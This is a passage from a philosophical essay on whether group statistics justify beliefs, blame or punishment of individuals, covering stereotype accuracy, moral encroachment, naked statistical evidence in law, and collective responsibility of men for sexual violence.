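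Accurate figures can also mislead. The philosopher Jessie Munton distinguishes between whether a statistic is accurate and where it would continue to hold. A person may know the right percentage and wrongly assume that it reflects something lasting about the group. The Cosmos Club, for example, had no Black members until Franklin's election in December 1962, although W. E. B. Du Bois and several eminent scholars at Howard University, a few miles away, would have been obvious candidates. Earlier, the club had turned down the Black journalist and diplomat Carl Rowan, and eleven members had resigned in protest. If most Black people in the building in 1995 were still staff, that reflects the club's admissions and Washington's labour market. It is not evidence of what Black people are suited to do, and it would be a poor guide to the next club along the street.

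People may also believe they are using frequencies when they are judging by resemblance. Gendler introduces Franklin as the author of *From Slavery to Freedom*, leaves out his race for a paragraph, and then guesses that her readers have already assumed he is Black. That assumption is correct, but base rates would not have led readers to it. In a short guide she found to the best books on American slavery, none of the seven authors in the opening list was of African descent, as far as she could tell.

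### How accurate stereotypes are

Psychologists have tested stereotypes by asking people to estimate percentages and comparing the answers with official figures. In 1978 Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt asked several groups of Americans, including students and members of a church choir, what percentage of Black Americans, and of Americans overall, had finished high school, were out of work or had suffered a violent crime. The respondents mostly got the direction of the differences right and, if anything, underestimated their size.

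In 2015, the psychologist Lee Jussim and his colleagues reviewed this and later research and concluded that many stereotypes about race and sex are fairly accurate. When researchers averaged the beliefs of a whole sample, the averages usually correlated with the measured differences between 0.5 and 0.9, which is high for social psychology. One person's beliefs correlated less strongly, commonly between about 0.4 and 0.7.

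Other stereotypes were much less accurate. A 2005 study led by Antonio Terracciano compared people's beliefs about their own nation's typical character with personality test results in 49 cultures, and found a median correlation of 0.04. In 2018 the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood reported that Americans thought 38 per cent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2 per cent. They also thought 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the true figure was about 6 per cent. The participants who greatly overestimated the number of murders by Muslim extremists are another example.

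Critics have also questioned the successes. A high correlation shows that people know which differences are larger and which are smaller, but someone who believed every gap to be three times its real size could still get a perfect correlation of 1. The studies also favour traits that governments count, such as schooling and unemployment, over traits they don't, such as laziness and greed. Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian object that estimates of percentages may not measure stereotypes at all if people hold stereotypes as generic sentences. This objection seems to me the most serious for anyone who wants to defend stereotypes in everyday use, because a person can give a sensible percentage on a questionnaire and still act on the generic sentence in a lobby.

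Jussim and his colleagues also report that people rely much more on information about the individual, when they have it, than on stereotypes. In the experiments they cite, individual information correlated with people's judgments at about 0.7, and stereotypes at only 0.1 to 0.2. But those experiments typically gave participants the relevant facts. The woman at the club had to notice a suit at a glance, and the stereotype may have influenced her judgment before she did.

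### Can a well-supported belief wrong someone?

Gendler thinks that the problem would remain even if the statistics were accurate. She cites experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that these neighbourhoods had more Black residents. Many participants, especially liberals, then rejected the figures. Gendler counts this as a loss of information. But people who do absorb such figures also absorb associations that they reject, and must make an effort to suppress them. She concludes that a society structured by race makes it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

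Later studies cast doubt on part of her evidence. She relied on findings that white students did worse on a test of concentration after talking to a Black experimenter, and that reminders of a negative stereotype lower people's test scores. In 2016 a replication in 23 laboratories, using a different task, found almost no sign that self-control runs down with use, and a large Dutch study in 2018 found no effect of such reminders on girls' mathematics scores. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* replies instead that people can know a statistic without it coming to mind whenever they meet someone, and can arrange their surroundings so that it seldom does. The Cosmos Club is an odd illustration of the dilemma in any case, because the accurate judgment there was also the fair one.

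The philosopher Rima Basu offers a harder case in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*. Basu imagines a waiter called Spencer who cites real research showing that Black diners in the United States tip less than white diners on average, and concludes that the Black diner in his section will tip badly. He insists that he bears nobody ill will. Basu takes it that Spencer wrongs the diner and asks how. We care what others believe of us as well as how they treat us, so Basu finds it too narrow to answer, as many people would, that he does so only if he goes on to give worse service.

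Spencer's reasoning is weaker than he thinks. A lower average tip does not show that a given diner is likely to tip badly, and waiters who expect poor tips may earn them by giving poor service. Better figures could repair the example, but Basu's question would remain. Her answer draws on Strawson. According to Quanbeck's *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, she thinks we owe it to one another to form beliefs about people as people, not as things whose behaviour we predict.

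The idea is more persuasive in an example from Basu and Mark Schroeder. A man with a drinking problem has been sober for eight months. At a reception a guest spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home his wife smells it and concludes that he has started drinking again. He may well feel that she owes him an apology for believing this, even if she never voices the belief. Yet she had good evidence. Basu and Schroeder don't want to say that she was both fully rational and in the wrong, so they appeal to moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs more evidence when a mistake would wrong someone. On this view, the smell of wine wasn't enough to justify her belief about her husband, although it would justify believing that a stranger had been drinking.

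Bolinger explains more exactly how the stakes matter. To accept something, in her sense, is to take it for granted and stop considering that it might be false. One test of whether you may do so is whether the best thing to do on your actual evidence is also the best thing to do if you were certain. If the two differ, you may not take it for granted. Suppose that the woman at the club had seen only that Franklin was Black, and was 90 per cent confident that he was staff. Handing him the ticket saves her a minute if she is right. If insulting a guest is 50 times as bad as losing a minute, the expected value of handing it over is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50, or −4.1. Looking for a uniform instead has an expected value of zero. If she were certain, she would do best to hand over the ticket, but at 90 per cent confidence she does better to look for a uniform, so she may not take it for granted that he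 is staff. On these figures she would need to be more than 98 per cent confident.

Bolinger does not think a higher percentage is always enough, because the evidence must also give some reason to dismiss the possibility of error. She adds that mistakes of this kind fall repeatedly on the same people. The Brown Daily Herald's *In lecture, Franklin says African American history has been neglected* (2004) reports that a white man at a hotel in Oklahoma City had also taken Franklin for a valet. "These people don't deserve my anger," Franklin told the paper. A single mistake about a coat is minor, but a lifetime of them is harder to bear, and white members of the club did not face this.

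Evidentialists hold that only evidence bears on what it is rational to believe. They can agree that the woman should have looked for a uniform, but say that the harm of an insult affected what she ought to do, not what she ought to think. Quanbeck sets out a related objection, made by James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson and by David Enoch and Levi Spectre. If the wife's belief that her husband has been drinking wrongs him, then surely her being 90 per cent confident of it does too. Moral stakes can raise the threshold of evidence for outright belief, but there is no such threshold for being 90 per cent confident. She would then be rational and still wrong her husband, which is the result Basu and Schroeder hoped to avoid.

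Quanbeck replies that someone who believes a thing treats the question as closed, while someone who is merely confident can go on asking. A wife who thinks "probably, but I should ask him" has left her husband room to explain. This seems to me the best defence of the idea that beliefs can wrong people, though it concedes much to evidentialists, since it bases the probabilities on the evidence and criticises people for closing the question too soon. Georgi Gardiner, who defends evidentialism, argues that we should look beyond the single belief to the wider understanding behind it. Two visitors may give the same percentage for how many Black people at the club are staff, but differ because one attributes it to the club having shut Black people out for decades and the other finds it natural.

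In *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025), Erin Beeghly doubts that any single theory can cover all the cases. She uses "stereotyping" neutrally, to mean judging people by the groups they belong to, and argues that it is sometimes permissible and can be wrong for several reasons. Her view fits the examples here better than a single formula would. The woman at the club misjudged the evidence and gave an order when a question would have been enough. Spencer may have his figures right and still treat a diner unfairly. Nobody in these examples was accusing a stranger of a crime, and a high probability is an even weaker basis for blaming someone than for guessing who works in a cloakroom.

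### When everyone judges by the group

A habit that does little harm in one person can have different effects when a whole population adopts it. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model to study this in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*. Indirect reciprocity means that people help those known for helping others. In the model, people from two groups of equal size meet in pairs, and each can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 3. Some always help, some never do, and the rest help only people in good standing. They can judge someone by her own record, which may take effort to learn, or by her group's reputation, which takes none. An observer forms a group's reputation by judging what one randomly chosen member did and applying that judgment to the whole group.

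In this model, judging people by their group sometimes produces more cooperation than judging them individually. This happens when everyone hears the same news about groups but people hold private, conflicting opinions about individuals. Group reputations are cruder, but people agree on them. That agreement matters because disagreement does a lot of damage to cooperation, since a refusal to help looks justified to one observer and selfish to another. Judging people individually works better when news about individuals spreads more widely than news about groups.

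But this benefit is fragile. When individual records are hard to check, people who rely on group reputations do better than those who don't, and the habit spreads. It can persist after checking becomes easier, even where everyone would gain by dropping it. The habit also makes the population vulnerable to people who never help anybody. If others judge me by what a random member of my group did, my own generosity hardly affects how they treat me, so I gain by keeping my money. In the version of the model where everyone shares the same information and relies entirely on group reputations, cooperation collapses once such people appear.

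Real people do not judge everyone outside their circle by a single observation. The model also assumes an infinite population, which makes each person's effect on the group's reputation negligible. One generous neighbour might noticeably improve the reputation of a village of 50, but one person can't do much for the reputation of a billion Muslims, or of all the Black men in a large city, by behaving well. A person whom strangers judge by the reputation of such a large group gets little credit for their own conduct.

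## A stolen phone and two suspects: from group statistics to blame

Someone takes your iPhone from a seminar room while you are getting a drink. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room. You hardly know either of them, and your only evidence about who took it is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal iPhones. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), Buchak asks what you may conclude about Jake.

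The tenfold difference is an assumption, not a real crime statistic. If it holds for people like these two, the man is guilty of 10 out of every 11 thefts in which one man and one woman are the only suspects. The probability that Jake took the phone is therefore 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Buchak thinks you should be about that confident that he did it, and should bet on him if you had to choose one of them with only money at stake. But she doesn't think you should believe he did it or blame him.

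Now suppose that men and women steal phones equally often, but a witness who is right nine times out of ten tells you that she saw Jake take yours. The probability that he did it is 90 per cent, slightly lower than before. Yet Buchak argues that you can now reasonably believe that Jake is the thief. If you accused him because of the statistic, he could fairly protest that you know something about men in general and nothing about him. He could not make that protest if you relied on the witness, because her report is about him.

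The contrast comes from an older puzzle in law. In a standard example, based on a Massachusetts lawsuit from the 1940s, a blue bus hits a car at night, and the car's driver can prove only that one company runs 80 per cent of the city's blue buses. A civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not, but Buchak reports that most courts would reject this one. She expects a claim to succeed in a second case, where two companies run equal numbers of green buses and a witness who is right 75 per cent of the time says which company's bus it was.

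| Evidence | Probability | Enough for belief, in Buchak's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Men steal ten times as many phones | 91% | No |
| A witness saw Jake | 90% | Yes |
| One company runs most of the blue buses | 80% | No |
| A witness identified the green bus | 75% | Yes |

Buchak tests whether confidence based on a statistic is easier to overturn than confidence based on a witness by adding a new witness to each bus case, also right 75 per cent of the time, who names the other company. Confidence falls to 57 per cent where it started from the statistic and to 50 per cent where it started from a witness, so the statistic holds up slightly better.

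So you can become more confident of something and still be right to stop believing it. Suppose Jake looks guilty, so you believe he took the phone. You then learn that his expression is a reaction to cold medicine and, at the same time, that men steal far more phones than women. Your confidence may go up, but you have lost your reason for thinking it was him.

### Why blame follows belief

Degrees of confidence work well for bets and many everyday decisions. When deciding whether to carry an umbrella, you consider how likely rain is and how unpleasant it would be to get wet. Blame doesn't seem to work like that. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that one person shoplifted a candy bar, and 20 per cent sure that another stole from a hungry orphan. If the second theft would be a hundred times as bad, multiplying badness by probability would assign the second suspect about twenty times as much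 blame. But most people would feel mildly indignant at the shoplifter and would not yet blame the other suspect at all.

Buchak concludes that blame should depend on what you believe, not on how confident you are. Under her rule, you should blame someone if and only if you believe (or know) that they did wrong, and in proportion to how serious the wrong was. She suggests that this may be because resentment involves a view of what happened. If you resent Jake, you see him as the person who took your phone, but you can bet that he took it while leaving open that it was Barbara.

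People sometimes blame more cautiously when they are unsure. If a colleague misses a meeting, you may hold back because she might have an excuse. Buchak proposes comparing this attitude with how you feel about a colleague who merely came late but certainly had no excuse. The two attitudes usually differ, whereas they could be identical if uncertainty only reduced the amount of blame. You are slightly annoyed with the latecomer, but you have a bigger complaint against the absentee that you aren't yet sure you are entitled to make.

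Courts don't scale punishment to the jury's confidence either. They ask the jury to decide whether the defendant did it, and don't give two years in prison if the jury is 90 per cent sure of guilt and four years if it is 95 per cent sure.

Someone who wants to do without belief can reply that blaming is an action like any other, which we should take when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Blaming people because of a group they belong to could be an especially serious harm, which would explain why 91 per cent is too low. Buchak answers that a high enough probability would then outweigh the harm, but that even if 99.9 per cent of people like you steal, nobody may blame you for stealing on that basis alone. She concedes that her opponents could accept blame in such extreme cases without revising our ordinary judgments very much. Her answer therefore depends largely on whether 99.9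 per cent really is too low.

### Twenty-five prisoners and one dead guard

In 1979 the American legal scholar Charles Nesson described a prison yard with 25 identically dressed prisoners and one guard. The guard trips and knocks himself out. A witness, too far away to recognise anybody, sees one prisoner hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The man in the shed then rejoins the others, and nobody can tell which one he was.

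The probability that any given prisoner took part in the killing is 24/25, or 96 per cent. If that is enough to blame one prisoner, it is enough to blame all 25, because the evidence against each is the same. You would then blame and resent all 25 equally, while knowing that one of them is innocent. Setting a higher threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a yard of 1,000 prisoners with one innocent man, where the probability is 99.9 per cent.

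In *Truth, Knowledge, and the Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, Littlejohn sets out a serious argument for punishing them anyway, then rejects it. Suppose that punishing a guilty person is worth +1, punishing an innocent one −10, letting a guilty person go −1 and letting an innocent one go 0. If 99 of 100 prisoners are guilty, punishing one at random has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10, or 0.89, compared with −0.99 for letting him go. On the same values, punishing Jake (0) would also be better than letting him go (−0.91).

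On these figures, punishment is the better choice whenever guilt is more than 83 per cent likely. The threshold depends entirely on the values. Voltaire thought it better to let two guilty people go than to make one innocent person suffer. If we replace the −10 with −2 to match, the threshold drops to 50 per cent, and a court should punish anyone who is more likely guilty than not. Littlejohn objects that this kind of reasoning can lead a court to punish people even when it would be unreasonable to believe they are guilty. Punishment expresses blame, and a court should not express blame for something it has no good reason to believe the defendant did.

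A simpler objection is that nobody should knowingly punish 100 people for 99 people's crimes. Littlejohn once found this decisive but changed his mind. Suppose different juries convicted 100 prisoners, each on good evidence. A perfectly reliable informant then reveals that exactly one of them was framed, but dies before saying which. This would be a good reason to review the cases, but Littlejohn thinks we could still justifiably believe each prisoner guilty. So the problem in the yard must have something to do with the evidence against each prisoner, not just the fact that one of them is innocent.

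The yard example also leaves the act unspecified, since the 96 per cent is the probability that a prisoner took part somehow, whether by striking a blow or by holding the guard's legs. Schauer (2021) points out in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* that courts don't start with a defendant and then ask whether he committed some unspecified act. The phone case avoids this difficulty because we know exactly what the thief did.

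### What the figure leaves out

The puzzle also arises outside courtrooms. Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical Resentment*, imagine a workplace where almost everyone speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs. It would be ridiculous to resent a particular colleague on that basis, although a reliable friend's report that he had done this could be enough. You also couldn't admire a philosopher for having the courage to speak truth to power just because nearly everyone in his school had it, without knowing anything he had done. Undeserved admiration doesn't wrong the person admired, so the problem can't just be that statistical blame wrongs its target.

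Jackson offers a version with nothing at stake in *Belief, credence, and evidence* (2018). You know that either a man or a woman is wearing a hat, and that men are ten times as likely to wear one. Jackson thinks you still shouldn't believe the man is wearing it. If that is right, moral encroachment can't be the whole explanation, since a mistake about the hat would wrong nobody.

In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the missing element is a causal link. If Jake stole the phone, the theft helped cause the witness's report, but it didn't cause him to be a man. This describes the difference well but doesn't explain why it matters. In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (2020), Krauss cites the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman's objection that Thomson never shows why evidence needs such a link to be reliable. Thomson herself called the question very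 hard.

In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher argue that statistics arouse suspicion because beliefs based on them are not sensitive. A belief is sensitive if you would not hold it if it were false. If Jake were innocent, the witness would probably not have named him, but men would still steal ten times as many phones as women. With Spectre, they also give courts a practical reason to care about sensitivity. If courts convict people because of group statistics, someone they will convict either way has less reason to obey the law, and the prisoner in the shed might as well have joined in. But Enoch and Spectre admit that this reason may not apply to private resentment.

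Sensitivity also seems too strict as a general rule for belief. Enoch and Spectre point out that you surely believe your close friends have different four-digit PINs from yours. That belief is reasonable, even though your only evidence is the number of possible codes and you would believe the same thing if a friend's PIN matched yours. This is a less serious problem for a rule about blame, since the example doesn't involve blame. Blame responds to what someone did, and a statistic that would be the same whatever Jake did is little evidence of his conduct.

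DNA evidence supports this view. Suppose the police find blood at a crime scene and match it to someone in a database whom they had no other reason to suspect. The strength of the match depends on statistics, but the result would very probably have been different if this person had not been there, and Enoch and Spectre allow that resentment may be acceptable. Now suppose scientists discover a gene whose carriers nearly all speak ill of their friends. It would be absurd to resent a carrier for having the gene, because he would have it even if he had never said an unkind word.

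Smith defends another proposal, based on what would need explaining, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* Evidence gives a claim "normic support" if it would be abnormal for the evidence to be true and the claim false. If the witness turns out to be wrong about Jake, we want an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. But if Barbara turns out to be the thief, there is no mistake to explain, because women commit one in 11 of these thefts.

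However, statistics can sometimes make an exception puzzling too. If 99 per cent of kettles of a certain make boil water and yours doesn't, you will want to know what is wrong with it. Silva, in a 2025 article on legal standards of proof, accepts that purely statistical evidence can sometimes give normic support, but argues that the account can still explain why such evidence usually isn't enough in court. This defends the account but makes it harder to apply, since we need to know which exceptions call for an explanation. Jackson had already complained that Smith leaves this open.

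Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, holds that a court should find a defendant guilty if and only if it is rational to believe that the defendant is guilty. He uses Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a rational belief must stay probable under any further supposition compatible with it. If we suppose that the innocent man in Nesson's yard is either the first prisoner or the second, the probability that the first is guilty falls from 96 to 50 per cent, so it was not rational to believe that he was guilty. The phone case is harder for this theory. If the only possibilities are that Jake did it and that Barbara did it, no supposition compatible with Jake's guilt makes it less likely than 10/11, and the belief passes the test. Dividing the possibilities more finely can reverse that result, but then we need a reason for choosing one division over another.

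Enoch and Spectre doubt that any single explanation covers every case and offer several partial ones. You usually know a lot about a colleague, and this may already include anything the statistic could add. The person may also not be typical of the group, just as two people at a seminar may not be typical of men and women in general. It is also fair to ask why you have only this evidence, since looking up theft rates by sex without ever asking Jake about the phone is an odd way to investigate.

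All these points apply to real disputes, but we can remove them from the example. Suppose you learned about the gossip at work from a report you had to read, you know nothing else about one colleague, and you are on holiday and can't ask anyone. Resenting that colleague still seems wrong. Enoch and Spectre concede this, and suggest that we may have to settle for a messy account and accept statistical resentment in a few surprising cases. But sensitivity applies here too, because the report would have been the same if this colleague had never gossiped.

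### The case for trusting the numbers

According to *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, most legal commentators think that statistics alone are not enough to prove what happened on a particular occasion, but a minority, including Krauss, think the reluctance to use them is excessive or misplaced. Krauss argues that statistical evidence alone should be able to support a conviction. A trial is mainly meant to find out what happened, so a court needs a strong reason to disregard evidence that would help. Disregarding it harms victims and the people a guilty defendant goes on to hurt. Krauss adds that philosophers exaggerate how often courts refuse to rely on statistics.

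Defenders of statistics also point out that witnesses are fallible. The American judge Richard Posner wrote that "all evidence is probabilistic", and that statistical evidence is merely explicitly so. In 1,000 thefts like the one in the seminar room, blaming the man every time would be wrong about 91 times, while relying on the witness in the other version would be wrong 100 times. If avoiding mistakes were all that mattered, it would be better to rely on the statistic.

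But the two methods lead to mistakes about different people. The 91 people wrongly blamed because of the statistic would all be men, and all 91 guilty women would escape. The witness's mistakes would affect about 50 men and 50 women. Some critics complain that relying on such statistics makes it a crime to belong to a group. Littlejohn replies that any fallible evidence is unfair in this way to somebody, such as an innocent person who looks like the thief. That is true, but an honest witness's mistakes need not affect the same group every time.

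Even so, Posner's point implies that a statistic can weaken the case against one person without being enough to blame another. Suppose that men do steal ten times as many phones as women, and that the 90 per cent reliable witness says it was Barbara. The odds are then 10 to 9 that it was Jake, because the base rate outweighs the report, as it did with the pilot's Cambodian fighter. It is sensible to blame neither of them until more evidence turns up.

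Krauss has three replies to Buchak. Some people may actually believe Jake is guilty, others may think high confidence is enough for blame, and trials may not be meant to assign blame the way people do in private life. The first two depend on judgments that many readers won't share. The third is the strongest, particularly for civil cases, where the main question may be who should pay, but it would not answer Buchak's claim about personal resentment.

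Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, makes the best case for liability based on statistics alone. When several companies could have caused an injury and there is no way to find out which of them did, refusing to hold any of them liable can be a serious injustice to the injured person. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court of California considered the claims of women who had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many firms had made the drug, and the women could not tell whose product their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each firm's market share. A firm could have to pay a woman even if it hadn't made the pills that harmed her, so paying would not show that it had made them. Statistics are a more acceptable basis for liability than for blame, because a firm can be liable without being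 to blame.

Prison is different because it expresses blame as well as imposing a burden. The philosopher Larry Laudan nevertheless argued that criminal courts should convict on weaker proof than they now require. He compared the risk of becoming the victim of a violent crime with the risk of being falsely convicted of one. Pardo (2026) continues the debate about legal proof and how to allocate errors. Even if Laudan was right about how many mistakes a court should risk, that would not show that a private person may resent Jake because of his sex.

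### Using the figure without accusing anyone

Statistics about groups are often a good reason to act. Buchak describes a doctor choosing between two drugs for a patient whose group is much more likely to have a certain harmless condition. One drug works better for people with the condition, and the test for it is painful and expensive, so the doctor should use the statistic. A police officer at a checkpoint has similar evidence that members of a group are more often unfit to drive on a stretch of road. Stopping more of them might make the road safer, but Buchak thinks the officer should not do it. Unlike the doctor's choice, the officer's reflects on people's character.

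She finds it harder to say whether a shopkeeper may watch a teenager more closely than other customers. Doing so protects his stock but also treats the teenager as untrustworthy. He can avoid the problem by putting the expensive goods behind the counter, which affects all customers equally. Similarly, people at a seminar can lock their phones away during the break, whoever is in the room.

After the theft, you can ask both Jake and Barbara what they saw, ring the phone, and find out whether anyone else came in. Searching only Jake's bag would be close to accusing him. You may also resent the thief without knowing who it was, because the thief certainly did something wrong. In the same way, the guard's family may resent the men who killed him without knowing which prisoners they were. Enoch and Spectre suggest that statistics might support attitudes towards whoever fits a description, but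 not towards a particular person.

You may also say that men steal more phones than women, if it is true. That is a claim about rates, and people who want to prevent thefts may need to make it. But as with the attendants at the Cosmos Club, a group can account for most of the thieves even though few of its members are thieves. Suppose that one man in 1,000 and one woman in 10,000 steals a phone in a given year. If there are as many men as women, men commit 10 out of every 11 thefts, as in Buchak's example. Anyone who resents men for these thefts also resents the 999 men in 1,000 who stole no phone that year.

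## Men and sexual violence: common advantage without organisation

Although men commit most rapes, most men are not rapists. As with phone theft, the crime figures are no reason to resent a man who has done nothing wrong. The American philosophers Larry May and Robert Strikwerda nevertheless argued, in *Men in Groups* (1994), that in some societies men are collectively responsible for rape. They based this on the claim that most men in these societies benefit from rape and are similar to the rapist, not on how many rapists are men.

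May and Strikwerda rejected four other views about who or what is responsible for rape: that only the rapist is, because only he committed the act; that nobody is, because rape is a biological response to stimuli; that everyone is, because women as well as men contribute to a culture that encourages rape; and that patriarchy is, but no person or group. If contributing to the culture were enough to make someone responsible, women who contribute to it would be responsible too. That may be why they also appealed to benefit and similarity, which set men apart.

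### The argument, and a parallel about race

Bryant (2020), in *Individual Responsibility for Structural Injustice*, a master's thesis on sexual assault in Canada, describes the men in May and Strikwerda's argument. In a society that supports rape, every man is a perpetrator, a possible perpetrator, a bystander, a beneficiary or an unwitting contributor, or several of these at once. The argument behind this has roughly five premises:

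1. Many men who have never raped anyone share attitudes with men who have, and might have done the same in other circumstances.
2. Men encourage these attitudes in one another, which creates a climate where rape is more common.
3. Men who could oppose that climate, or stop a particular rape, often do nothing.
4. Men gain from what the threat of rape does to women.
5. People share responsibility for a harm if they share the attitudes behind it, add to it, let it happen or gain from it.

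Some men fit only one of the first four descriptions. They are responsible only if that description is enough by itself, so each premise needs its own test.

The philosopher Howard McGary made a parallel argument in 1986 about what he called "loosely structured groups", such as a privileged racial group. Feinberg had taken solidarity to mean that people care strongly about one another's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGary thought a group could have enough solidarity for collective responsibility without such concern. Its members may support or benefit one another as members, and may keep racism or sexism going without realising it. For example, a white foreman who hires his neighbours' sons may think he is only helping people he knows, but if all his neighbours are white, he is also helping to keep Black applicants out.

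In both arguments, the members gain from what others do, or pursue private gains that happen to coincide. Neither argument involves a common plan or anyone with authority to act for the group.

### Being like the rapist

The premise about shared attitudes resembles Feinberg's example of the drunk drivers, in which only luck separated the driver who hit a pedestrian from the others. May and Strikwerda likewise held that which men become rapists is largely a matter of luck. In *Rape, Group Responsibility and Trust* (1995), a reply in the same journal, a critic asked them to clarify how this fits with their claim that rapists are fully responsible for what they do.

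Both claims can be true. A drunk driver is fully responsible for driving drunk, even though it is luck whether he meets a pedestrian. The comparison fails for a different reason, which is that Feinberg's lucky drivers had all driven drunk, whereas a man who might have become a rapist in another life may have done nothing wrong in this one. Many ordinary people would probably do terrible things under enough pressure, and we don't blame them for what they would have done.

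An attitude can be a fault in itself. If a man thinks that a woman who says no is just playing hard to get, people can criticise him for thinking so, even if he never acts on it. But he isn't to blame for a rape that somebody else committed. And even if most men in a place think this way, a particular man may not.

### Laughter at dinner

The premise about climate is a more promising ground for blame because it concerns conduct. Bryant describes a dinner during his first months at university. He mentioned that he had spent some time with a woman he had recently met, and another student repeatedly asked whether he had slept with her. When he said no, the student mocked him as unmanly and the other men laughed.

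Bryant doubts that the student was consciously hostile to women. He thinks the student was applying two common norms, that men should always be up for sex and that they should be the active partner. The laughter punished a man who had failed to live up to them. In such company, men can come to see a woman's reluctance as an obstacle to overcome.

Nobody could trace a particular rape to that dinner, and one person's laughter makes almost no difference to a whole culture. Defenders can fairly reply that May and McGary were interested in attitudes that do serious harm only when many people accept them. If each person could excuse himself because his own contribution was tiny, nobody would be responsible for such harms.

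Even so, the reply supports blaming only the people who contributed, and only for what they did. The philosopher Gregory Mellema counts praising a wrong as a way of being complicit in it. A man who congratulates a friend on what he knows was an assault is therefore complicit. The students who laughed at Bryant did something much less serious, and some of them may not have seen any connection with sexual violence. Whether this excuses them depends on whether they should have known better. A student who told the questioner to stop, or who was eating at another table, contributed nothing.

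### Who gains

A woman who fears rape may turn down a night shift, avoid walking home alone or depend on a man for protection. A man may then get the shift, or have more power over a partner who is afraid to go out without him. In 1977 the philosopher Susan Rae Peterson called the state a "male protection racket".

Janna Thompson points out that benefiting from a harm is different from causing it. A man who gets a night shift because a woman turned it down, afraid to walk home afterwards, did not frighten her. He may not even know why she turned it down, and he can't give her back the freedom to walk home without fear.

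The meaning of "benefit" is also unclear. Rape may leave men better off than women without leaving them better off than they would be if nobody committed it. A father who collects his daughter from the station every night is less afraid than she is, but he would be better off if she could walk home safely. A man whose partner still has trouble sleeping years after an assault would also be better off if nobody committed rape.

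Defenders can reply that an advantage gives people a reason to leave things as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that benefiting from a harm might make people responsible for prolonging it, though not for having caused it. Suppose a manager knows that women avoid the late shift because the car park is dark, and he puts off repairing the lights because he prefers an all-male crew. He deserves blame, but a colleague who gets the same shifts and keeps asking for the repairs does not. Both men benefit equally, so the manager is blameworthy because of his decision about the lights.

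### A group that cannot decide anything

Peter French refused to hold groups such as men or white Americans collectively responsible, because they are not organised enough to be moral agents. Men have no procedure for making decisions and no officers with the power to act for them. They do enforce standards on one another, as the students at Bryant's dinner did, and French treated enforced standards as one feature of an organisation. But men cannot meet to change those standards.

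Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, proposes a less demanding test. A group can act, or fail to act, as a group if its members' conduct is explained by their thinking about what the group can do. To apply this test to men, we would have to find out how far men act because of what they think men as a whole can do, for example to keep men in power. Members of a club who conspire to keep women off its committee would pass the test, but men who interrupt their female colleagues just because they like to talk would not, even if there are millions of them.

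The best reply to French is that May and Strikwerda's claim doesn't require men as a group to be an agent. Bryant reads the claim distributively, so it is no objection that men have no decision-making body. But the claim then has to be true of each man, and it plainly isn't true of some, such as those who have spent years working against sexual violence or who have been raped themselves.

May and Strikwerda claim only that most men in some societies benefit and are similar to the rapist. This allows for exceptions, but it doesn't support the conclusion that *men* are responsible if "men" includes a boy whose teacher abused him. A defender could say that a man who campaigns against rape still enjoys advantages over women. Those advantages may give him reason to keep campaigning, but they hardly justify resenting him.

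The philosopher Jan Narveson sorts groups by whether members are free to join and to leave, and thinks that their responsibility shrinks, and may disappear, when they are free to do neither. Most men did not choose to be men and are not free to stop being men, but they can choose who they drink with and how they behave in that company.

### Bystanders who could have organised

The remaining premise is that men fail to oppose sexual violence. Its natural support is Virginia Held's 1970 argument that even a random collection of strangers can be to blame for doing nothing. In one of her examples, passengers in a subway car watch a man beat up someone who can't defend himself. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, adds that the attacker is too strong for any one passenger, but two could stop him.

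Held thinks we can blame the passengers as a group for failing to act, although they have no way of making decisions. Both the danger and the remedy have to be evident. If it isn't clear what to do, as when her three pedestrians argued over the man who needed a tourniquet, she blames the bystanders only for failing to organise themselves. The philosopher Stanley Bates replied that such people are less random than Held suggests, because they face the same emergency and can talk to one another.

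Petersson shows why being able to talk matters. Suppose somebody is trapped under a girder that two people could lift, and you and I are the only ones who know. If we have no way of communicating and the victim dies, nobody is to blame. If I refuse even to consider what we could do together, I am to blame as an individual. But if we agree to lift and then argue about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies, Petersson thinks the two of us may be to blame as a group.

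The world's roughly four billion men and boys don't meet these conditions. They may know that sexual violence is common, but most rapes happen out of their sight. No remedy is as evident as lifting a girder, since people disagree about what would work. And four billion people can't coordinate. Petersson thinks even the population of a single country will rarely, if ever, qualify. He would instead blame particular people who could have got others to act, and smaller groups that failed together.

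Some groups of men do meet the conditions. Members of a sports team may hear a teammate say what he plans to do to a girl who has passed out upstairs. The danger is obvious, they can talk to one another, and all they have to do is stop him and get her home. If they do nothing, they are to blame in the same way as the passengers. Women who overheard him and could have helped would be to blame too.

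Held thought that if a random collection of people is responsible for failing to act, every member is responsible, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid objects with the case of a passenger who does everything she can. She calls the police and asks aloud whether anyone will join her, but the others avoid her eyes. She belongs to the group that failed, since the others should have acted with her, but she did nothing wrong. Schmid concludes that the group failed, but the blame falls on those who refused. The same reasoning would excuse a man on the team who tried to stop his teammate and got no support.

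### Dividing the blame

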